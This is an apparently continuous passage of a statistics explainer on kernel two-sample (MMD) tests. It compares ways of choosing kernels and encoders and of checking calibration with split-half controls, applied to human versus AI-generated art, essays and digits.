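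These language models are all several years old, and the power figures could be quite different for current ones. But the explanation doesn't depend on the models' age, and it would also apply to a deep kernel trained on pictures pooled from several image generators, such as the five that Mukherjee and Chang compared with Monet.

### Combining kernels without splitting

MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, both published in 2023, use all the data for the test and combine many kernels in a single decision. The kernels are typically Gaussian and Laplace, with a range of bandwidths.

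MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, is a less wasteful version of the Bonferroni correction:

1. Choose the kernels and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Compute squared MMD with each kernel for the original labels and for a first set of shuffles, which gives each kernel its own null distribution.
3. Test each kernel at a level of u times its weight. Use a second set of shuffles to estimate how often at least one kernel would reject if the null hypothesis were true.
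4. Find the largest u that keeps this rate at or below alpha.
5. Reject if any kernel exceeds its adjusted threshold on the original data.

Setting u to alpha would give the Bonferroni correction. With ten equally weighted kernels and an alpha of 0.05, each kernel would be tested at a level of 0.005. If the kernels always gave the same result, step 4 would raise this level to the full 0.05. For real collections, the level is somewhere between the two. The analyst can also see which kernels led to a rejection, and their bandwidths suggest the scale of the difference.

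MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, merges the kernels into one number before testing:

1. Choose the kernels without using the labels.
2. Divide each kernel's squared MMD by the root mean square of its similarities in the pooled sample. This puts the kernels on a comparable scale, and the divisor stays the same when the labels are shuffled.
3. Combine the results with a soft maximum, (1/λ) log(average of exp(λ × result)).
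4. Run an ordinary permutation test on the combined number.

The larger λ is, the closer the soft maximum is to the true maximum. For three results of 3, 1 and 0, the average is 1.33 and the maximum is 3. The soft maximum is 2.07 when λ is 1 and 2.89 when λ is 10. If only one kernel in twenty could detect the difference, a plain average would shrink that kernel's result, whereas the soft maximum mostly preserves it. When several kernels each give moderate evidence, all of them contribute to the soft maximum.

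### Learning several kernels that complement one another

Adding kernels doesn't always increase a test's power. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *DUAL* that some sets of five kernels, drawn at random from twenty, had more power than all twenty together. In another experiment, they paired one strong kernel with each of three others. The one with the most power by itself largely duplicated the first kernel's results, and the one that differed most from the first was too weak to contribute much, so the remaining kernel was the best partner.

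Their test, MMD-DUAL, therefore learns kernels that are both powerful and different from one another. It does split the data, so it combines the two approaches:

1. Divide the data into a training half and a test half.
2. On the training half, adjust the kernels to maximise T = n² U<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>U. Here U lists the kernels' squared MMD estimates, and Σ measures how much those estimates (multiplied by n) vary together under the null hypothesis.
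3. Convert the estimates into uncorrelated components and record whether each is positive or negative.
4. On the test half, compute the components again and keep those whose signs match the training half. The test statistic is the sum of their squares.
5. Match each item in one group with an item in the other, swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeat the selection in step 4. Do this many times to set the threshold.

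The matrix Σ prevents the method from counting the same evidence twice. If two kernels each give a result two standard deviations above zero, T is 8/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results. T is therefore 8 when the results are uncorrelated, but 4.2 when their correlation is 0.9, barely more than the 4 that one kernel would give by itself.

Step 4 drops components that look like noise. Under the null hypothesis, each component keeps its sign about half the time, which roughly halves the threshold. A component that reflects a real difference keeps its sign more reliably as the sample grows, so the statistic loses little while the threshold stays low. Choosing components after seeing the test data would normally raise the false-positive rate, but step 5 prevents this by repeating the selection for every set of swapped labels.

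### How the approaches compare

English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) compared several of these methods in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, using a significance level of 0.05 and 1,000 trials for each setting. Their first data set, Blob, has nine clusters of points in a three-by-three grid. The clusters are round in one distribution and mostly slanted in the other, with the same centres and the same variance in each coordinate. In the second data set, one group contains images of all ten digits and the other lacks 4, 6 and 8. They shrank these images to 7 by 7 pixels and used no encoder.

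They also tested their own new method, which doesn't use MMD. It blends random pairs of items, one from each group, in unequal proportions and adds noise. If the two distributions are the same, a blend with 80% from the first group and 20% from the second has the same distribution as a blend with the proportions reversed. The test measures the difference between these blends at several noise levels and combines the results by their ranks among the shuffles.

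The table shows power. The single-kernel rows are for Gaussian kernels.

| Test | Blob, 90 per group | Blob, 180 per group | Blob, 360 per group | Digits, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median bandwidth | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| Bandwidth chosen on half of the data | 0.097 | 0.195 | 0.557 | 0.091 |
| MMDAgg | 0.123 | 0.405 | 0.935 | 0.585 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.931 | 0.622 |
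| Bandwidth chosen on extra data | 0.203 | 0.514 | 0.962 | 0.158 |
| Blending test | 0.141 | 0.526 | 0.999 | 0.769 |

On the Blob dataset, a test with the median bandwidth has no more power than one that rejects at random at the same significance level. Most pairs of points come from different clusters, so the median distance is too large a bandwidth to capture the shape of each cluster. It can also be too large for art that pools several styles.

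Splitting the data leaves fewer points for the test, but it is well worth doing in this case because it replaces a useless bandwidth with a good one. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE do better still, and with 360 points per group they perform nearly as well as the test that chooses its bandwidth on a separate sample of the same size.

The digit results are less clear. The single-kernel tests rescale each pixel by its median difference between images, or by 0.0001 if the median is smaller than that. The edges of these images are nearly always black, so this rule probably gives far too much weight to rare marks near the edge. That would explain why even the test with extra data detects so little, and the advantage of combining kernels on digits may be smaller than the table suggests. A random forest trained to classify the images on half the data and tested on the other half had a power of 0.433, so splitting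 alone does not explain the 0.091.

English and colleagues didn't include deep kernels or MMD-DUAL in their comparison. Zhou, Tian and colleagues compared MMD-DUAL with a deep kernel, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE on Blob, on real and generated digits, and on two versions of the ImageNet photograph collection. MMD-DUAL had the highest power on all three. This suggests that learning kernels can raise power by more than splitting the data lowers it. However, each group found that its own method performed best, and neither compared the methods on art or essays.

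### What splitting costs when data are scarce

In the Blob results, splitting the data loses power mostly because fewer points are left to test, and perhaps a little because fewer are used to choose the bandwidth. With 360 points per group, the split test uses 180 to choose the bandwidth and the other 180 for testing, and its power is 0.557. The test with extra data has almost the same power, 0.514, when it uses 180 extra points to choose the bandwidth and tests 180. Its power rises to 0.962 when it uses 360 extra points to choose the bandwidth and tests all 360 originals.

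This loss can decide the result of a test on a small collection. Mukherjee and Chang needed six images per group to detect the difference between human and Stable Diffusion art in 95% of trials. An analyst who used half the images to choose a kernel would need twelve per group to run the same test, and the learned kernel could hardly improve on that detection rate. With eight images per group, the split would leave four for testing, which is too few to reject at the 0.01 level with any kernel.

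With a few hundred items, such as the school's essays, a fixed kernel or a combined test is a better choice than a learned kernel. The combined tests MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE seem sensible defaults, and the analyst can add a linear kernel to their collection of kernels to cover a simple difference in means. Learned kernels are more useful with thousands of items, or when the embedding doesn't already separate the sources well.

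Training the kernel on separate data avoids the loss. The school could train on last year's essays, and a museum could train on paintings by other artists, then test every item in the current samples. The test is still valid if the training data come from different sources, but its power depends on how well the kernel transfers. Zhang and colleagues trained kernels on text from ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-2, then tested them on three language models left out of training. On these new models, the standard deep kernel had 32% to 51% power, while MMD-MP had 60% to 78%.

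## How does the embedding change the result?

An MMD test on essays or paintings compares only their embeddings, so it can't detect a difference that the encoder doesn't record. Suppose the school's encoder recorded only the topic. Both groups answered the same prompts, so the test would find no difference between them even if the model wrote every essay in verse. With an encoder that also recorded style, the same 400 essays could give a clear rejection.

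As with the kernel, choosing an encoder without using the labels doesn't raise the false-positive rate. But the choice affects the test's power and can make squared MMD several times larger or smaller.

### What an injective embedding guarantees

Mukherjee and Chang argued in 2025 that the embedding step loses nothing if it is injective, meaning that two different works never get identical embeddings. They state that applying a characteristic kernel to injective embeddings gives a characteristic kernel on the original works. MMD is then zero only if the two sources have the same distribution of works, not just of embeddings.

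If P and Q differ, they give different probabilities to some set of works, such as essays that open with a question. No work outside that set shares an embedding with a work in it, so the corresponding set of embeddings also has different probabilities under P and Q. The two distributions of embeddings therefore differ, so their MMD is positive with a characteristic kernel.

In 2026, Mukherjee and Chang used a counting argument to defend the assumption that different inputs get different embeddings. An embedding of 1,024 numbers can take more than 10<sup>5000</sup> values, which they consider far more than the number of meaningfully different pictures. That makes accidental collisions unlikely, but an encoder can also discard information by design. Many sentence encoders read only about the first 512 tokens of a text, so two long school essays that differ only in their last paragraph can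 get the same embedding.

Even when the assumption holds, it ensures only that the true MMD is nonzero when the distributions differ. Like a characteristic kernel, it doesn't guarantee that a test with 200 essays has enough power to detect the difference. An injective encoder might record a difference in style in one coordinate, but on such a small scale that variation in the other coordinates hides it. If an encoder shrinks a small difference in means by a factor of ten and changes nothing else, squared MMD falls by a factor of about 100, and the test needs roughly 100 times as many essays for the same power.

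### How far an error in the kernel can move squared MMD

Mukherjee and Chang also consider replacing a good embedding with a cheaper or shorter one. If the replacement changes the similarity of every possible pair by at most ε, squared MMD changes by at most 4ε. This is because each of the two within-group averages can change by up to ε, and the between-group average, which counts twice, can add up to 2ε.

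If replacing the embedding changes each squared distance by at most η and the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ stays the same, squared MMD changes by at most 2η/σ².

The paper calls this a "safety guarantee" and gives the example of ε = 0.01, which limits the change to 0.04. That is small compared with a squared MMD of 0.8, but some of the paper's values are much lower, such as 0.018 for one comparison of human art with Latent Diffusion. To guarantee that kernel error could not account for all of that 0.018, ε would have to be below 0.0045 for every pair of pictures.

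The bound is also a worst case. If the new embedding raised every similarity by 0.01, the changes would cancel and squared MMD would stay the same. The change reaches the full 4ε only when similarities rise within the groups and fall between them, or the reverse. In most applications the analyst doesn't know ε, because finding it requires the better embedding that the replacement was meant to avoid. The bound is therefore of little help in deciding whether a small squared MMD is real. The permutation test is more useful for that, because it computes the shuffled values with the same imperfect kernel.

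### Pixels against a trained encoder

Raw pixels are an injective embedding because they are the image itself. Mukherjee and Chang compared them with LeNet-5's 84-number embedding on three pairs of digits, using 100 trials per setting and a significance level of 0.01. The table shows how often the test rejected the null hypothesis.

| Digits | Pixels, 6 per group | Encoder, 6 per group | Pixels, 10 per group | Encoder, 10 per group |
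|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The LeNet-5 encoder does far better on the similar-looking pairs even though it discards most of the image. Pixel distances depend heavily on where a digit sits and how it slants. Two 4s drawn a few pixels apart may share hardly any dark pixels, while a 4 and a 9 in the same position may differ only by a single stroke at the top. LeNet-5 has learned features that depend on that stroke and not on position or slant.

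Mukherjee and Chang cite the digit result as a reason for using CLIP on art. The result does show how much the representation can matter, but it is a poor guide to art because the digit encoder's training data included thousands of labelled 4s and 9s, the same classes being compared. CLIP was not trained to separate human paintings from Stable Diffusion's. A closer parallel would be an encoder trained on the other eight digits and then tested on 4s and 9s.

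### Human and generated art in three image spaces

For art, Mukherjee and Chang compared three encoders: CLIP, DreamSim and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. DreamSim's developers trained it on generated images to predict which pictures people find similar. The autoencoder compresses a picture into the latent space where Stable Diffusion generates images. The table gives squared MMD, averaged over the ten styles.

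| Encoder | Human art and Stable Diffusion | Human art and Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.235 | 0.163 |
| DreamSim | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | 0.047 | 0.018 |

They had predicted this order. In their view, CLIP was trained on human-made images, so generated pictures are semantic outliers in its space. DreamSim reflects human perception, which generated pictures satisfy fairly well. Stable Diffusion was trained to imitate its training images in the latent space, so its output should be closest to human art there.

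But the same order could arise without any of this. The autoencoder produces 16,384 numbers, arranged in a grid that follows the layout of the picture. Moving a face to the left changes many of them, much as it changes pixels. The embeddings of two Baroque paintings may then differ about as much as those of a Baroque painting and a generated one. In that case all the similarities are close to one another, so squared MMD is small whoever made the pictures. CLIP ignores much of the layout, so consistent differences between sources affect squared MMD more.

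The table offers weak evidence for this second reading. If generating in the latent space made the distance small, Stable Diffusion should benefit at least as much as Latent Diffusion. But its squared MMD in that space is 20% of its CLIP value, compared with 11% for Latent Diffusion. This evidence is weak because the two generators are closely related. A better check would be to run all three encoders on pairs of human styles, such as Impressionism and Ukiyo-e. If CLIP again gave the largest values and the autoencoder the smallest, the order would not be specific to comparisons with AI-generated images.

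Values from different encoders are no more comparable than values from different kernels. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured how closely artificially altered photographs matched real ones taken in bad conditions. It used Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the data, instead of MMD. CLIP gave smaller distances than DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. But generative methods came out well ahead of rule-based ones with both encoders, so the ranking of methods may stay the same even when changing the encoder changes the values.

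The test rejected the null hypothesis in all 90 of Mukherjee and Chang's comparisons, which covered three encoders, ten styles and three pairs of sources. They conclude that the encoder affects the size of the difference but not whether the test can detect it. This is true for those samples, which had up to 250 images per group, but not in general. In their digit experiment, with six images per group, changing the encoder moved the rejection rate for 4s and 9s from 0.08 to 0.99.

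### What CLIP and its rivals respond to

CLIP was trained on images with captions, so it best represents what captions mention, such as the subject and the named style. The DINO family was trained on images alone. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compared the similarities each encoder assigns to the same set of pictures and found groups that DINOv2 separates but CLIP merges. A difference between two such groups would be much harder to detect with CLIP.

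*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tried to predict which cluster of training images most influenced a generated picture. DINOv2 picked the right cluster out of twelve in 18% to 19% of cases, and one CLIP-based method in 15%, even though CLIP had defined the clusters. The paper suggests that DINOv2's sensitivity to geometry and low-level detail helps. But DINOv2 seems a doubtful choice for questions about artistic style, because *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) found that DINOv2 features are much better at retrieving pictures with the same content than pictures in the same style.

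CLIP also responds to writing inside a picture, and researchers can mislead it by adding false labels to images. Mukherjee and Chang note that several Latent Diffusion pictures in the art comparison contain the visible words "Renaissance Art Style". An encoder that reads those words could separate the pictures from real Renaissance paintings largely by the text rather than by how they are painted.

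Image noise can also affect the result. Mukherjee and Chang added random noise to copies of 200 paintings in each of three styles and compared them with the originals. This paired design pushes p-values towards 1, as it did for the digits, so it can hide a modest effect. The test still rejected for all three styles at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and for Renaissance paintings at 3 (a ratio of 1 means the noise is as strong as the picture). A grid watermark never led to a rejection. The CLIP embedding therefore reflects some loss of image quality, and the high p-values at weaker noise levels don't show that it ignores milder degradation.

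### Why one comparison gives both 0.837 and 0.235

Mukherjee and Chang's main art analysis also uses CLIP to compare human pictures with Stable Diffusion's, style by style. Its squared MMD averages 0.837, more than three times the 0.235 in the table above. A further analysis of several generations of image models gives 0.23. Sample size can't explain the gap, because the unbiased estimate has the same average at any sample size.

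UMAP is the most obvious possible explanation for the lower values. The paper states that the main analysis used UMAP to reduce the 1,024 numbers to 64, but it doesn't say whether the two analyses with the lower values did the same. An earlier passage says that the researchers generally apply UMAP in their empirical work, but their code stores both full and reduced versions of the CLIP embeddings, so it's unclear from the text alone which version those two analyses used.

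UMAP is a likely cause because it links each picture to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked pictures stay close and unlinked ones move apart. If human paintings are linked mostly to other human paintings, and generated pictures mostly to other generated pictures, the two sources can end up in separate clusters, turning a modest but consistent difference into a wide gap.

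The reported values are about what two such islands would produce. With 250 pictures in each group, slightly more than half of all pairs consist of one human and one generated picture. If the groups don't overlap, the median distance is therefore one of the shortest distances between them. Similarities between the groups are then mostly 0.607 or less, while similarities within a compact island are close to 1. Squared MMD is therefore at least about 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or 0.79. The paper's values for the ten styles range from 0.788 to 0.876.

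If this explanation is right, 0.837 is a poor measure of how different the pictures are. Once the islands are separate, moving them further apart also widens the bandwidth, so squared MMD hardly changes. Mukherjee and Chang point out that 0.837 is close to their value for Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e, 0.859, and infer that the differences are similar in size. The two values could be close just because UMAP fully separated both pairs.

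### Whether UMAP keeps the test valid

UMAP can exaggerate a difference without causing false positives, provided the analyst fits it to the pooled pictures without their labels, as Mukherjee and Chang do. If P = Q, a picture's neighbours are then as likely to come from one group as the other, so the map cannot separate the groups by source.

If the program's result depends on row order and all the human pictures come first, the order could reveal the labels. Shuffling the rows before fitting removes that risk.

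UMAP complicates claims about small samples. In their implementation, the target dimension must be smaller than the number of items, so a map with 64 dimensions needs at least 33 items per group. The digit trials used only three to ten images per group, which was possible because the researchers first applied UMAP to all 10,000 test images and then drew small samples from the result. Someone with only six works from each source could not repeat the procedure.

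Two sets of experiments varied the number of dimensions. On digits, with 50 images per group, reducing the full 84 numbers with UMAP changed squared MMD by less than 0.1 on average at ten dimensions, and hardly at all at twenty. With six images per group, the test rejected the null hypothesis in every trial for 0s and 7s, both at ten dimensions and with the full embedding. Mukherjee and Chang take this as evidence that UMAP largely preserves the result, but LeNet-5 had already grouped each digit into a compact cluster, so UMAP had little left to separate. On art, if UMAP caused the change from 0.235 to 0.837, it must have changed the similarity of some pairs by at least 0.15.

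The art experiment used 5, 10, 16 and 32 dimensions as well as the full 1,024. Each reported result is the largest number of pictures per group that any of these settings needed for a 95% rejection rate. Seven of the eight results are 17, which the paper acknowledges is the smallest sample for which UMAP can produce 32 dimensions. The eighth is 9, so the 32-dimensional setting can't have contributed to it. These figures don't show whether UMAP helps or harms power on art. Comparing rejection rates with and without it, at the same sample sizes, would answer that.

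### Sentence encoders and counted grammar

For patents, Mukherjee and Chang used the sentence encoder GIST-small, which places texts with similar meanings close together. That suits a comparison of chemistry with electricity, where the goal is to detect a difference in subject. It is less suitable for the school, because the school has already matched the prompts and may care more about how the essays are written. If a model rewrote each student's essay in stiffer prose but kept the content, a good sentence encoder would give the two versions almost the same position.

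*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compares texts without a neural encoder. A program counts 67 features that the linguist Douglas Biber proposed in 1988, including past-tense verbs, adjectives before nouns and nominalisations (nouns such as "decision" that come from verbs), and their frequencies in each text serve as its embedding. The paper tests each register, or situation of use, separately, comparing generated news with human news and generated conversation with human conversation.

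They rescaled every feature by its mean and standard deviation in human texts, so that common features would not outweigh rare ones. They also set the bandwidth for each register using only human texts, so that different models' distances from the same human sample can be compared. The texts were all about 400 tokens long, because the counts become stable only around that length. The method would therefore work poorly on short answers or social media posts.

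To check that the features were informative, Nieth and colleagues trained a logistic regression on them to tell human texts from generated ones. It classified 92% to 99% of new texts correctly within a single register, and 88% when they pooled all five registers. Logistic regression can only add up the features with different weights, so most of the difference must be visible in weighted sums of the counts, and even a linear kernel would probably detect it.

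People can also interpret counted features. After a rejection, the school could see that the model uses more nominalisations and fewer past-tense verbs than its students. The dimensions of a neural embedding have no readable labels. This is Nieth and colleagues' main objection to MAUVE, an earlier score that compares human and generated text using a language model's embeddings.

The counts don't capture meaning, and nearly all of them stay the same when an essay's sentences are shuffled. If a model used the same anecdote in every essay but varied its grammar as much as students do, the repetition would hardly affect the 67 features, but it would probably show up in a sentence encoder's embeddings. Neither method is likely to detect that one group gets more dates wrong. Nieth and colleagues accept that their features don't cover every systematic difference in language, and that a text close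 to the human distribution isn't necessarily accurate or well told.

A general-purpose encoder can also overlook what specialists care about. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the MMD between a training data set and a reference set from the same field to predict how well a language model would perform after training. They used a large text encoder to represent each item as 4,096 numbers. The correlation with actual performance averaged 0.86 in mathematics, 0.77 in medicine and 0.72 in science, but it was weak in finance and law. Liang and colleagues suspect that generic embeddings represent professional conventions poorly. That is plausible, but the weak correlations may be equally well explained by the fact that only one of the eight candidate data sets in each of those two fields was on topic.

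### Choosing an encoder before seeing the result

Mukherjee and Chang say they chose GIST-small over another sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because it had a better signal-to-noise ratio in their MMD framework. This is harmless for patents, where chemistry and electricity are already known to differ. In a comparison of human and generated essays, picking the encoder that best separates the two groups would cause too many false positives, just as picking the kernel with the lowest p-value does.

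Mukherjee and Chang recommend using several complementary encoders, partly because CLIP learned mostly from Western images and may represent other artistic traditions poorly. An analyst can combine several encoders in one valid test in the same way as they would combine kernels. The school, for example, could use the larger of two standardised squared MMDs, one from the sentence encoder and one from the 67 features.

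## What does a split-half negative control show about calibration?

A split-half negative control runs the test on two random halves of one source, so any rejection is a false positive. The school could divide its 200 student essays into two groups of 100, treat one group as if the model had written it, and run the test as usual. At a level of 0.01, a calibrated test should reject no more than about one in a hundred such splits.

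### Running the control

One split can't measure a rate that low, so the analyst repeats the procedure:

1. Pool the items from one source, such as the student essays.
2. Divide them at random into two halves with no items in common.
3. Run the whole pipeline on the two halves, including any step that shortens the embeddings or sets the bandwidth, and record the p-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with new random halves.
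5. Compare the rejection rate with the level, and the p-values with a uniform distribution.

Uniform p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth fall below 0.1 and half fall below 0.5. Checking the whole distribution uses every split, whereas the rejection rate at 0.01 depends on a handful. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) plots the observed false-positive rate against the level, so a perfectly calibrated test follows the diagonal. On simulated data that weren't normally distributed, three established tests deviated noticeably from the diagonal. Those tests take their thresholds from large-sample formulas, which can be wrong for a particular data set.

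A permutation test needs no such formula, and the proof of its validity covers any exchangeable data. The control therefore mainly checks whether the program meets the conditions of the proof. For example, an analyst might fit UMAP to each group separately. Mukherjee and Chang warn in the notes to their 2026 code that this would inflate differences, because each group would get its own map. The control will reject far too often and expose this mistake if the analyst splits the essays before the UMAP step, but not if it starts from finished UMAP coordinates.

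A faulty threshold is harder to spot. With 100 shuffles and a level of 0.01, leaving the +1 correction out of the p-value roughly doubles the false-positive rate, so a thousand splits would give about 20 rejections instead of 10.

Random halves also share the same processing, so the control can miss a processing difference between the AI and human data. In AI-ArtBench, Stable Diffusion's pictures have a higher resolution than the human ones. Two halves of the human art have the same resolution, so the control would pass even if resolution alone separated the two sources. To test whether resolution has this effect, the analyst could shrink a random half of the Stable Diffusion pictures to the size of the human ones and compare it with the other half.

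### The controls for digits, patents and art

In 2025, Mukherjee and Chang ran one split-half control per source. For each of the ten digits, they drew 800 images and compared one random half with the other, which gave p-values from 0.034 to 0.701. They did the same for human art, Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion, with 400 pictures per half, and got p-values from 0.14 to 0.53. None of the 13 controls was significant at the 0.01 level.

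These p-values are a little lower than one would expect. If they were uniform, the chance that all 13 would be 0.701 or lower is only about 1%. But it is easy to find something odd in 13 numbers after seeing them, and the published code creates the halves correctly, so chance is the most likely explanation. A few hundred more splits would have settled whether it is the right one.

The 2026 paper has 46 controls, again with one split per source: ten for digits, three for patent sections, 30 for art (three sources in each of ten styles), and three for the Monet paintings and two generators' imitations of them. None of the 46 rejected the null hypothesis. Mukherjee and Chang conclude from the patent controls that the method "does not detect differences where none exist".

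Three splits are too few to support that conclusion, and even 46 are not enough. The two researchers ran 500 trials for each pair of digits at each of eight sample sizes to measure power. If they had also compared one digit with itself in the same program, they would have had 4,000 trials for estimating the false-positive rate.

### How many splits are enough?

The table shows what an analyst can conclude when no split leads to a rejection. The upper bound is the highest false-positive rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

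| Splits, none rejected | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 46 | 63% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 5% | Almost zero | 1.0% |

A test that rejected five times as often as it should would still pass all 30 art controls about one time in five. A calibrated test would fail at least one of them 26% of the time, so a single rejection would have been no reason for alarm. Using all 46 controls lowers the upper bound on the rejection rate to 6.3%, if the rate is the same for digits, patents and art.

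It takes 299 splits without a rejection to bring the upper bound down to 1%, but a test whose true rate is exactly 1% would go that long without one only 5% of the time. It makes more sense to run many splits and count the rejections. In 1,000 splits, a test with a true rate of 1% will reject between 4 and 17 times in about 97% of cases. If the true rate is 2%, the count has about a 70% chance of being 18 or more. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 splits.

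If the embeddings already exist and each test takes around a second, running the control on 1,000 splits takes less than 20 minutes on a laptop. Refitting UMAP for every split would take longer.

All 1,000 splits can come from the same 200 essays. With a valid permutation test, the chance of rejecting is at most 1% for any fixed pool, so one pool is enough to check the program. Fresh data is more useful for a test that relies on a large-sample formula, because the test may be well calibrated on one pool but not on another. *Beyond χ²* (2026) used fresh data, running 1,000 simulated experiments at each of two sample sizes, with both samples drawn from the same source, and compared the rejection rate with the significance level. It also calculated thresholds from 1,000 simulated pairs with no difference, and these gave nearly the same detection rates as permutation thresholds.

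Monet's paintings are a fixed set, but an image generator can produce two new samples for every trial. The analyst can also use new prompts each time, as in a real comparison.

### What random halves cannot reveal

Random halves are exchangeable whatever the pool contains, because the computer assigns the labels at random and every labelling is equally likely. A correct permutation test would therefore pass the control whether the pool consisted of 200 unrelated essays or 20 essays by each of ten students.

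In a real comparison, each item's label is its source, and the items within a cluster of similar items usually share a label. A test can therefore pass thousands of random splits and still give far too many false positives on the real comparison.

Suppose a developer has 200 outputs from one model, ten for each of 20 prompts. For simplicity, assume any two outputs from the same prompt have a similarity of 0.7 and any two from different prompts have a similarity of 0.6. The test shuffles individual outputs, and its threshold at the 0.01 level is about 0.0017. The result depends on how the developer divides the outputs into halves.

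| Division into halves of 100 | Pairs within a half that share a prompt | Pairs between halves that share a prompt | Expected squared MMD | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whole prompts in each half | 9.1% | 0% | 0.018 | Always rejects |
| At random | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 | Rejects about 1% of the time |
| Five outputs from every prompt in each half | 4.0% | 5.0% | −0.002 | p-value of 1 |

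All the outputs come from one model, so every rejection in the table is a false positive if the developer wants to draw a conclusion about the model in general. The random split does not reveal this problem, but splitting by prompt gives a squared MMD about ten times the threshold.

This matters when the developer compares two models. If each model answered its own 20 prompts, the comparison resembles the first row, and the test could reject even if the models were identical. If both models answered the same 20 prompts, it resembles the last row, and the test could miss a real difference.

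### Splitting by prompt, artist or date

In a cluster split, the developer keeps related items together by randomly assigning whole prompts to the two halves, then runs the test and repeats this with new assignments. If the rejection rate is well above 1%, the outputs are not independent for the purposes of the test. Shuffling whole prompts instead of single outputs, as described earlier, should then bring the rate down to about 1%, which the developer can check with the same cluster splits.

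For art, the natural cluster is often the artist. In Mukherjee and Chang's random halves, paintings by the same artist could end up on both sides. An analyst could instead put all of each Baroque painter's works in the same half. If the test then rejected often, the analyst would have reason not to draw conclusions about Baroque painting in general. Student essays could be split by class or teacher for the same reason.

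A split by date is harder to interpret because it isn't random. If the school compares autumn essays with spring essays and the test rejects, the students may have improved, or the teacher may have set different topics. Either way, the school learns that student essays change over time, so a difference between this year's model and last year's students might have nothing to do with AI.

Generated data can also be split by date. A company can update a model without changing its name, so comparing outputs from two different weeks can reveal whether the analyst sampled one model or two. Monet painted his water lilies over about three decades, so splitting them by date would compare early paintings with late ones. If early and late Monet were as far apart as Monet and a generator, measured with the same kernel and bandwidth, the distance between Monet and the generator would look much less remarkable.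 A test could still reject the null hypothesis in both cases.

Splitting the data by cluster requires enough clusters. There are only ten ways to split six artists evenly, so the analyst can't estimate a rejection rate of 1%, however many paintings there are.

### When nearly every p-value is 1

A control can also fail because its p-values are too high. When Mukherjee and Chang compared digit images with noisy or watermarked copies of the same images, 45 of the 48 p-values were 1.00 to two decimal places. Only about one in 200 uniform p-values would round to 1.00.

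The pile-up comes from the pairing, although the researchers call it "extreme robustness". Each image has a near-copy in the other group, much as every prompt appears in both halves in the last row of the table above.

Mukherjee and Chang attribute the negative squared MMD values in these tests to the variance of the unbiased estimator. Variance would scatter the values on both sides of zero, but all 48 were negative. In the 2025 split-half controls on digits, which had no pairing, the values did fall on both sides, ranging from −0.0005 to 0.0025.

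The results for paintings show why the pairing matters. The table gives some of the p-values for noisy copies, where a lower signal-to-noise ratio means stronger noise.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Realism | Renaissance | Post-Impressionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | Below 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

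Mukherjee and Chang conclude that minor artefacts, at ratios of 10 or more, don't cause false positives. But the p-value for Renaissance paintings fell from 0.98 to 0.69, which suggests that the noise was already changing the embeddings at a ratio of 10. A p-value of 0.69 would be unremarkable in an ordinary test, but here the starting point is close to 1. Because of the pairing, checking only whether the p-value was below 0.01 would miss this change.

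High p-values do no harm if the only aim is to avoid false positives. *Simulation-calibration testing for inference in Lasso regressions* (2024), a paper on choosing variables in regression, therefore checks both whether p-values are uniform and, more leniently, whether they tend to be at least as high as uniform p-values. But the paper also treats it as a sign of very low power when a test almost never gives a false positive.

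As with essays on matched prompts, the remedy is to swap labels at random within each pair. Each painting and its copy then stay in different groups, so the pairing affects the original and shuffled values equally.

Swapping within pairs can give the test much more power than shuffling all the pictures. In a simple example, each picture's embedding is a single number with a variance of 1, and noise raises it by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The example has 200 pairs and uses a linear kernel, so the test compares means. Shuffling all 400 pictures gives differences in means with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the true shift is only one standard deviation from zero and the p-value is about 0.32. Swapping within pairs reduces that standard deviation to about 0.01, so the same shift is ten standard deviations from zero and the p-value is as low as the number of swaps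 allows.

The paired test can show whether noise changes the embeddings at all. To find out whether noise would cause false positives in a comparison of different works, the analyst should add noise to one half of a split-half control. Repeating this with many splits would show how far the noise raises the rejection rate above 1%.

### Comparing human work with other human work

Some studies use split halves to set a baseline for the distance itself instead of checking p-values. In their grammatical comparison of human and generated texts, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of texts from each register's human corpus and calculated the squared MMD between them. The middle 95% of these values gave the typical range for two human samples. With 600 texts per set, the upper limit of this range was about 0.0025 in every register.

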